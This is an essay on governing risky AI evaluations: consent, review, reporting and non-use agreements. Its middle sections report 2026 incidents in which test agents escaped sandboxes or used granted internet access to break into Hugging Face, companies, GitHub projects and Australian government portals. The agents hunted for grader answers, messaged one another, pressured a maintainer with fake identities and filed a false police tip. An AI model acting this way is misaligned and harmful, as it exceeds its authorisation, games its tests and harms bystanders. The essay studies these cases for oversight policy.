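# Governing risky experiments by AI developers: consent, independent review, public reporting and non-use agreements

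## What counts as a risky experiment on other people

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the government institutes and private firms that check their work, run experiments to find out what those models can do. Most of these experiments hurt nobody, but some can harm people who never agreed to take part. In several experiments in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems or acted on them without permission. Doctors, biologists, physicists, climate researchers, road-safety officials and space agencies have all had to ask what experimenters owe the people they may hurt. Before anyone can apply their answers to AI, they need to know which AI tests raise the same question.

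### How developers test a model

An evaluation is a test, usually before release, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, lists among its techniques automated question sets, which give a broad but shallow picture of a model's abilities, and red-teaming, in which experts spend time trying to break a model's safeguards. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes two purposes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Some evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intended. Others, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to causing serious harm, compared with the tools they already have. For example, a model that can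 explain uranium enrichment does little for a novice without centrifuges but may do more for a state with a nuclear industry.

Developers switch safeguards off mainly to test for dangerous capabilities. They train the models they sell to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A tester who gets a refusal learns that the safeguard works, but not whether the model could have helped. The model's ability matters because outsiders may later bypass the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore defines a "pre-mitigation" model as one that refuses no user's query and ideally shows everything the model can do. Such a version may not exist if developers trained the model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so they then have to build a "helpful-only" model for the test.

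Once the refusals are removed, something else has to contain the model. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to stop a model under test from affecting anything outside it. The model might get files, programs and a mock company network to attack, but no working internet connection. European regulators use "regulatory sandbox" to mean nearly the opposite, a supervised trial in which real people encounter the system. In a live-internet evaluation, the model can reach real websites and systems, by design or by mistake.

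Isolating a test makes it less realistic. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) describes three limits of laboratory benchmarks: they tend to probe abilities that testers already know about, their results may not carry over to messier surroundings, and no test of the model alone can measure an effect such as lost jobs. These limits are a reason to run field trials, which are tests among real people, systems or places instead of in a closed environment. Musheno, by contrast, writes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks or real crises and that, after the recent failures of containment, they should not.

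### Three conditions

A risky experiment meets three conditions. Somebody runs it to learn something, nobody can be sure of the outcome beforehand, and some of the possible harm would fall on people outside the organisation running it.

The first condition follows ordinary usage in the philosophy of science. The 2025 paper *Intervention and experiment* adopts a definition of intervention as a deliberate, targeted disturbance of a system, made to gain new knowledge about it. Hansson's definition in *Experiments* (2015) is stricter, because it requires an experiment to subject an object of study to interventions that aim at a predictable outcome, or at least at predictable aspects of one. This is compatible with the second condition, since Hansson means only that the set-up must fix some aspects of the result, so that they would recur if the experiment were repeated, and nobody needs to know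 in advance which aspects those are.

Hansson also points out that experiments differ in the outcomes researchers look for. In a painkiller trial, they look for pain relief, which patients want anyway. In an experiment aimed purely at knowledge, they may look for an outcome that no sensible person would want except as part of the experiment. A hacking evaluation fits that description fairly well, because the tester has a model hack as skilfully as it can, which everybody hopes it will never do outside the test.

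Uncertainty comes in degrees. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have only limited experience of operating it. By that definition, a new bridge of known design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a computer in the frame, surely was. The engineering-ethics chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* counts even such a bridge as experimental to at least some degree. The second condition rules out routine checks with a well-known result, and probably not much else.

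*Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) counts any wrongful setback to someone's interests, including the violation of a right, as harm. By that standard, an AI agent that enters a company's server without permission has harmed the company even if it deletes nothing.

The people exposed fall into four classes, which can overlap:

- **Participants** are the people an experimenter studies, whether they know it or not. The 153 people in a laboratory trial of whether AI helped them with multi-stage biology were participants.
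- **Users** are people who use a product while its developer tries something out on it, such as a customer who opens a chatbot and gets the trial version. If the developer also studies how the customer responds, the customer is an unknowing participant as well.
- **Bystanders** are people or organisations that an experiment can harm but does not study. Hugging Face, an AI company, became one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into its systems during an evaluation.
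- **The public at large** bears harms that nobody can divide up person by person. Mollen gives the example of trials of facial recognition that turns out to be biased. The trial wrongs the people it misjudges, and it also damages an interest that everyone has in living in a society that treats citizens equally.

Van de Poel makes a similar distinction between risks that individuals mostly bear alone, such as nanoparticles in sunscreen, and collective risks, such as a reactor meltdown. The difference matters in practice because an experimenter has a list of participants and some way to contact users, but may not know who the bystanders are until something has happened to them. The public can respond only through institutions.

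### Hard cases

A rough check for the first condition is whether the organisation would do the same thing in the same way if it could learn nothing from it.

An experiment counts as risky to other people if it could harm them, whatever its designers intended. OpenAI ran its July evaluation in a sandbox, and nobody there planned an experiment on Hugging Face, but it was a risky experiment even before anything leaked. Whether a sandboxed test qualifies depends on what the model could do to outsiders if the sandbox failed. An agent trying to break into computers with its own safeguards off could do them a lot of harm, while a model that answers multiple-choice chemistry questions, with no tools and no network, has no way of reaching anybody.

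Comparing two versions of a chatbot on its users is harder to classify. Companies routinely run such comparisons, known as A/B tests, in which some users get version A, others get version B, and the company sees which does better. Mollen mentions A/B tests that affected people's emotions, romantic relations, careers and wages. The blog post *Experiments and Consent* defends the practice by arguing that if A and B are each all right to do, so is an experiment comparing them. On this view, only someone who wants to hurt people or break a duty to them should need approval and informed consent.

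The principle seems right when both versions are already known to be acceptable, and comparing two button colours does not need an ethics committee. With a new chatbot, though, the company may be running the comparison to find out whether both versions are acceptable. If version B flatters people more, and might feed the delusions of a user who is unwell, the comparison meets all three conditions. The post's own example has the same problem. An Uber self-driving car under test on public roads killed a pedestrian, and the post blames a driving system that was nowhere near ready for those roads. On that account, option B was never acceptable, and the people outside the car had no way of knowing that.

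A study of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology can put people outside the study at risk. Researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them the model and compare the results. The volunteers can consent to their own risks but not on behalf of everyone else, who face the larger possible harm. That harm could come from an accident with the materials, from skills that a volunteer takes home, or from a write-up detailed enough to serve as instructions. (Musheno asks developers to disclose enough for auditors to work with, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse.) The study therefore counts as a risky experiment when its tasks are realistic enough to teach the dangerous work itself. Researchers can choose safer tasks, but they then learn less about the danger they set out to measure.

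An ordinary product launch meets two of the conditions, since the company cannot foresee every effect and some effects may harm outsiders. It does not meet the remaining condition, because the company releases the product to sell it and would do so even if it learned nothing. But a company that first gives a model to one per cent of its users to see what goes wrong is running a field trial, which meets all the conditions.

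### Is mass deployment an experiment on the public?

Some critics would count ordinary launches as risky experiments too. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told a Berlin audience on 6 November 2026 that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment", as Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports. He said about a dozen people are running it.

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues that regulators should widen their definition of experimentation to cover digital, data-driven testing. Software companies used to finish a product before releasing it. Now they keep it in "continual beta", a permanent trial version, and watch in real time what people do with it, so their business depends on having a population to observe. She considers generative AI the extreme case. Lawyers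 have already used it to file briefs with invented citations and students have used it to cheat in exams, yet no formal mechanism requires anyone to consider such harms beforehand. Much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

An older idea from engineering ethics lies behind this. Van de Poel starts from the control dilemma, which is that people can still shape a technology while it is young but do not know its effects, and by the time they know them, the technology is hard to change. Some effects will be surprises however hard anyone tries to predict them. Introducing a technology is therefore an experiment, whatever its makers call it, and society does better to run it as one, in small steps, with monitoring and the ability to stop.

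Opponents reply that this stretches the word "experiment" to cover all innovation. Mollen cites several scholars who think the concept then loses its analytical value, and sets the idea aside to study actual research. If even the bridge in dispute is an experiment to some degree, the label no longer distinguishes experiments from other innovations. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, reports another difficulty, which is that a scientist controls an experiment in a way that nobody controls a society taking up a new technology.

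The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued since 2013 against thinking of new technologies as social experiments. According to van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), Peterson objects that the proposal would replace the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Van de Poel prefers to ask under what conditions the experiment is acceptable. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), Peterson criticised three possible motives for thinking this way. According to the Oxford University Press summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, nobody has formally tested the idea as an institution.

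The opponents have the stronger argument about the word "experiment". If every launch counts as one, either every innovator takes on the duties of a medical researcher, which no government is likely to enforce, or those duties are weakened until everyone can meet them. But Taylor is right about much of what companies do. A company that varies what its users get and measures the result is experimenting on them by any definition, and operating in the market doesn't excuse it.

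The narrow definition also has a drawback, because it excludes some actions that harm people. Hansson gives the example of Israel's transport ministry, which raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour in 1993 and to 110 in 1995. The director of the road safety authority announced an "experiment", but it had no study design, no principles for evaluating the result and no point at which officials would call it off. Doctors demanded the ethical review that a medical experiment would get, but were ignored. Road deaths rose. The ministry wanted shorter journeys and would presumably have raised the limit anyway, so this was not an experiment in the strict sense, but it still killed people. Similarly, a launch can do more harm than any test. If duties attach only to experiments, a developer can avoid them by measuring nothing, which is a good reason to apply product-safety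 and liability law to launches as well.

### Four duties

An experimenter who is accountable for a risky experiment has four duties to the people exposed and to the public. The duty to ask means seeking the agreement of those exposed, or of someone entitled to answer for them, and accepting a refusal. The duty to justify means explaining to someone who does not stand to gain why the knowledge is worth the risk and why no safer test would provide it. The duty to report means telling people what the experimenter did and what went wrong, soon enough for them to protect themselves. The duty to repair means stopping the experiment, undoing the damage where possible and paying compensation for the rest.

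Van de Poel gives a longer list of sixteen conditions drawn from medical ethics, but much of it fits under these headings. Asking covers approval by democratically legitimate bodies and the chance to withdraw, while justifying covers exhausting other reasonable means and expecting some social benefit. He also requires monitoring, information for the people affected, a willingness to stop, and compensation for irreversible harm.

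The duties depend on one another. Mollen observes that researchers can hardly compensate people they have harmed if they cannot identify them. An experimenter who keeps poor records therefore fails at repair, regardless of how much money is available. When experimenters cannot know in advance who the bystanders will be, they cannot ask for their consent, so the other three duties matter more.

Five mechanisms put these duties into practice. Consent meets the duty to ask, whether it comes from individuals or from a community through a vote or a representative body. Independent review meets the duty to justify, because a committee examines the reasons before the experiment starts and can refuse it. Public reporting meets the duty to report if it covers failures as well as results. Compensation meets the duty to repair as far as money can. In a non-use agreement, several actors commit not to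 run or deploy something. These agreements are for experiments that nobody has managed to justify, and they bind others who could run the experiment as well as the actor who first declined.

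## The AI tests of 2026 that reached outside organisations

Between April and July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted on other people's computer systems, and in the worst cases broke into them. Five sets of incidents became public between July and October. They differ in what the tester was trying to learn, who was harmed and how long those people waited to be told.

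The cases also differ in how the models got internet access. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox in July. In Anthropic's security tests, everyone believed a connection was closed, but it was open. In the other three cases, the testers gave the models internet access on purpose. A stronger sandbox does not help when testers grant access deliberately, so each of these failures needs its own rule.

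### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a sandbox that failed

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The models escaped their sandbox through previously unknown flaws, and by 11 July they were inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for the answers to the exercises. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and said that the models had run without its products' cyberattack filters (OpenAI, 2026).

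In a fuller account published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents (models working through a task on their own over many steps) ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Outside Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and OpenAI found that they had used four accounts on four outside services.

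Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own monitoring caught it and that staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They knew that an AI system was behind the attack but not whose it was, and they reported it to law enforcement as they would any other attack. When they tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked the work. They completed the analysis with a freely downloadable Chinese model run on Hugging Face's own machines.

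An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI's staff linked the two the next day and told Hugging Face on 21 July. OpenAI's first post credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is fair for OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had by then stopped the intrusion on its side and disclosed it.

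In its July account of what went wrong, OpenAI stressed how far the models had gone to solve a narrow test problem, and acknowledged that it needed better protections and monitoring during tests. In August it disclosed more failings. As early as late May, one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access, as well as an agent leaving messages for other agents. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff repaired the service and restarted the security tests, but the people leading the response did not know what the agents had been doing with it. OpenAI had also not switched on its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

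The exercises made the incident worse. The set of 898 included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents already had the right flag but wrongly concluded that the grader would require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without raising their scores. Other agents came across the messages and declined to join in.

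OpenAI carried on testing despite evidence of a leak in May and an unexplained breakdown in July. Although nobody could have written a rule against flaws that were still unknown, this case shows the need for a rule that testing stops after a leak until somebody understands it, and for a named person who can order the stop. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. For its most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

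### Anthropic's security tests: a connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April.

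Anthropic's tests had much the same purpose as OpenAI's. Each was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden item. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

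In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. The company's web address matched the name of a target that Irregular had invented. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. At some point in all four runs, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the software, including one that belonged to a security company. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further in. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

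Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, which had noticed nothing, and was still trying to reach the third when it published. In September it reported a much larger search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the new total as four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. By then Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

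Anthropic shifted its emphasis in explaining the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It said that the models had been misinformed and that it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm there for the sake of a narrow task. The August account is more convincing, because a wrong network setting explains why Opus 4.7 could reach a real company but not why it carried on after its own reasoning had identified the company as real.

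The mistaken connection is easier to fix. Someone should check before every run that a supposedly closed environment is closed. Anthropic now asks its partners to do this, and to word limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment, since a false statement gives a model reason to treat real systems as simulated. Neither measure requires weighing realism against safety, but the developer and its contractor do need to agree on who checks, because each can easily assume that the other has.

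### Tests with internet access granted on purpose

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had attacked, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI was comparing a new mock network with an older one by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

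The people exposed were mostly software developers. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer of the project, and it sent messages and files to other people too. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert. It told GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had approached.

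AISI stressed that no model had escaped. The institute had granted internet access itself so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble what a skilled human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' filters. It blamed its own choices fairly directly. In some runs a badly written task led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though the agent also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound. Nobody had set up live monitoring. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, as another factor from the institute's technical report, that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

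The other two cases did not involve tests of hacking skills. OpenAI trains and evaluates models on the kind of research questions users might ask, which the models are meant to answer from published statistics. One question in June concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that an experimental model then got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The model, which was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products, ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

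OpenAI's models had also visited sites run by the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though what they did there was less clear-cut. At the crime bureau, a public mapping tool returned internal settings and logs along with the statistics. OpenAI could not say how much of the information in the Victorian case the department had meant to be accessible. By 10 October, OpenAI had reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

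OpenAI found the Medicare breach, which no Australian agency had noticed, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents later tabled in the Australian parliament. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

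In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it had handled its response badly. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. It now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

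Anthropic's report of 9 October covers several more incidents. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes the best known, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July one of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it might have information and remembered seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* notes that they did not expressly forbid submitting forms.

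Anthropic found the fake murder tip on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to the Wall Street Journal as cited in Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, and its representatives met police officials the next day. The same report covered a model that sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) adds two cases in which models obtained public data without paying the usual fee, and a third involving a flaw in a university's public tool.

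Anthropic attributed most of these behaviours to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The murder tip looks like an exception, because nothing was blocking the model's task. Its task was to act on web pages that nobody had checked beforehand, and one of them had a form.

Deliberate access differs from the other two failures because somebody decides on it in advance and can be required to justify it. For each test, that person would have to explain why the model needs live websites, which ones it may use and what it may do there. OpenAI's research questions and Anthropic's random web pages would both have been hard to justify on those terms. After the Australian breach, OpenAI blocked live access in the research environments concerned and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. A duty to justify live access would require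 developers to consider whether a safer test is available, and one was, at least for questions about published statistics. Stored copies would presumably have worked for Anthropic's example tasks too, since submitting a form on a copied page sends nothing to the real website.

AISI's use of the live internet is easier to justify, because isolation would have made its test less realistic. But it already had fine-grained network controls on all its other evaluations, and it now requires a reason for internet access instead of allowing it by default.

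A rule that let models read public pages but not send anything would have stopped the false tip. The rule would also need technical enforcement, because the model in the Medicare case had a task that only involved reading, and it broke into the portal when the portal denied it the information.

### How long the affected parties waited

The table counts from the first known activity against the affected party. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days for the Medicare breach, counting from 18 June, the American date. It was already early on 19 June in Australia, so the wait is 83 days when both dates are Australian.

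| Affected party (tester) | Activity | Tester found it | Party told | Total wait | Wait after tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | from 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | at least 88 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| GitHub (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | by 4 August | at most 10 days | at most 7 days |
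| Services Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 83 days | at least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days | 9 days |

Most of the public anger concerned the last column, understandably in the Australian case, where the tester waited a month to report a vulnerability in someone else's server. But in every case except AISI's, most of the delay came before the tester knew anything had happened. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and nine to report it. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the smaller part of these delays. The larger part arose because testers weren't watching their tests, and AISI did much better largely because a general security alarm happened to go off.

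The affected parties were poorly placed to make up for this. Hugging Face caught the intrusion because it is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, but it could not tell where the attack came from. Services Australia did not notice the June break-in. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records but did not know a machine had written it.

The known cases also depend on which developers looked for them. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of theirs by searching old records after Hugging Face had made the subject public. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that its review had found no unauthorised dealings with the country's government systems. A short list of incidents may mean that a developer tested carefully or that it never searched. At least one report concerns another developer. The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*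 mentions that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' systems during a security test in May.

### How much harm the tests did

The testers described the effects on others as limited, and much of that description holds up. As of late July, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion and no sign of wider damage at the other services involved. Hugging Face agreed that nobody had tampered with its public models or software, but it still considered the attack serious. In late July it published a 23-page account, which Fortune (2026) likened to a science-fiction novel, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack unprecedented. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to make a large contribution to cyber defence.

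OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed anyone's medical records in Australia. The government did not dispute this, and Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, explained that the portal held only aggregate statistics. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

OpenAI's assurances about the portal also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its public statement later that month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The agency needed to know that on the first day, because stolen credentials can be used until somebody cancels them.

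Events can also go unreported when a company sets its own threshold for what counts as an incident. OpenAI decided that the episode at the Institute of Health and Welfare was not serious enough to meet its criterion for disclosure, since the data its models took appeared to be public. But by OpenAI's own account, the models had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, which most organisations would want to know about.

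Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report had limited impact, but that it did not want to play them down because the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more capable. The police confirmed that their system had marked the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. They also called the delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

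AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its test, although GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Pinsent Masons reports that the incidents led some commentators to wonder whether they were a stunt to show off how powerful the models are. The victim of one incident reported it to law enforcement before knowing whose models were responsible, which makes that explanation hard to believe in its case.

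The harm stayed small largely because other people took precautions. A volunteer read a code submission carefully, a police website filtered its spam, and the public code library's security system removed the harmful package within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. None of those people had agreed to be the last safeguard in someone else's experiment, and the next recipient may be less careful.

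Only Anthropic's account of its security tests is public. Smalley and Greig note that the company has not named the organisations its models broke into. Withholding the names may protect those organisations from further attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from asking them whether they thought the harm was limited.

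## Why one developer's own judgement is not enough

AISI left internet access open in its July test because it had judged the risk acceptable. OpenAI restarted its security tests without knowing what its agents had done to crash an internal service. Both wanted to find out how dangerous the models were, and nobody outside either organisation took part in either decision. More careful judgement would help, but when several organisations can each run an experiment alone, they will run too many harmful ones even if all of them are careful and mean well.

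Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the last estimates that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody. In a real case, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

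### The most optimistic actor decides

In the model behind the curse, several actors consider the same experiment. Its true value to the world is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm, but nobody can observe that value. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error that is independent of the other actors' errors. Every actor cares only about the common good and runs the experiment if its own estimate is above zero.

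Take an experiment that is in fact harmful, and let p be the chance that any one actor mistakes it for a good one. That actor holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody runs the harmful experiment is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1, a lone actor runs the harmful experiment 10% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one runs it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. The chance rises even though each actor is just as careful as the lone one, because the experiment goes ahead if any one of them misjudges it.

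The worse the experiment, the smaller p is. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of mistaking harm for benefit, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about half. Hardly anyone would run a disastrous experiment, while someone will nearly always run a slightly harmful one, which does little damage. The curse therefore does the most harm when an experiment is bad but not obviously bad.

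Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever has overestimated the item's value most. A larger group usually has a more accurate average estimate, but its highest estimate is further above the true value. When anyone can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the highest estimate, not the average.

### What a vote changes

Suppose five actors agree to run an experiment only if at least three of them approve. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful experiment, the group will approve it about 0.9% of the time, compared with 41% if any one of them could go ahead alone.

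Now suppose that the five are companies and that commercial pressure makes each of them more inclined to approve. Raising p to 0.3 represents this crudely. At least one of the five then runs the harmful experiment 83% of the time, and a majority approves it 16% of the time.

Requiring all five to agree may be safer still, but it also blocks good experiments. If each actor recognises a good experiment nine times in ten, all five approve it only 59% of the time.

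| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful experiment goes ahead (p = 0.1) | Harmful experiment goes ahead (p = 0.3) | Good experiment goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Three | 0.9% | 16% | 99% |
| Five | 0.001% | 0.2% | 59% |

If every actor must agree, the good experiment is blocked 41% of the time. The harmful experiment that any one actor can run goes ahead equally often, because the same formula produces both figures. A veto reverses the unilateralist's curse by letting the most pessimistic actor decide. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of whom can block a resolution, although they grant that some vetoes reflect national interests more than differing judgements about the common good.

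Majority voting filters out mistakes only while each voter is right more often than wrong. This limit matters for companies in the same business because they may all face the same pressure. If pressure raised p, each actor's chance of approving the harmful experiment, to 0.6, a majority of the five would approve it 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single actor chosen at random.

### Lifting the curse

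Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The first step is to share data and reasoning, because some disagreements disappear once everyone knows the same facts. This partly worked in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But the actors may not know who the others are, people who know the same facts can still disagree, and the information may itself be dangerous. For example, a developer that told its rivals about an unpatched software flaw so that they could judge whether a test was safe would be spreading knowledge of the flaw.

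An actor can also raise its own threshold without talking to the others. It asks what it would believe if its estimate were the highest in the group, since its decision matters only in that case. In the paper's worked example, each actor should proceed only if it estimates the value to be above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four, where 1 is the size of a typical error. To do this properly, an actor has to know roughly how many others could act and how they will reason.

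The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* develops this remedy further. It points out that the usual account of the curse assumes naive actors who follow their own impressions. A rational actor notices that its choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence against going ahead. But if everybody reasons this way, restraint stops being evidence, so the best shared strategy is to act only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen researchers are deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each judges it correctly 75% of the time. Those with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper would then be published 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive researchers. A majority vote would let it through less than 2% of the time, so even perfectly rational actors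 do far better by consulting one another.

The remaining option is for actors to defer to the group when they act, even if they privately disagree with it. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, each imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. National law does not solve the problem between countries, however, because the experiment can still go ahead in the most permissive country, just as it could if the most optimistic actor decided alone.

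A vote also requires deciding who takes part. Restricting it to those able to run the experiment tilts the result towards approval, because it leaves out anyone who thought the experiment a bad idea and so never built the means to run it. It also leaves out the people exposed to the risks. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including everyone affected may be morally better, but they do not settle the matter. For AI tests, the case for including outsiders seems strong to the extent that developers share a commercial interest, since adding more developers would then add more of the same bias.

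### How well the model fits AI tests

The formula assumes that an experiment has the same value whoever runs it. This assumption fails for AI tests, because a developer with a tight sandbox and live monitoring runs a safer test than one without them. One developer may therefore be right to run a test that another is right to refuse. Developers also mostly test their own unreleased models, so they run separate but similar experiments, and each harmful run does its own damage. The formula fits best where one actor is enough to cause all the harm, as when someone publishes a dangerous method.

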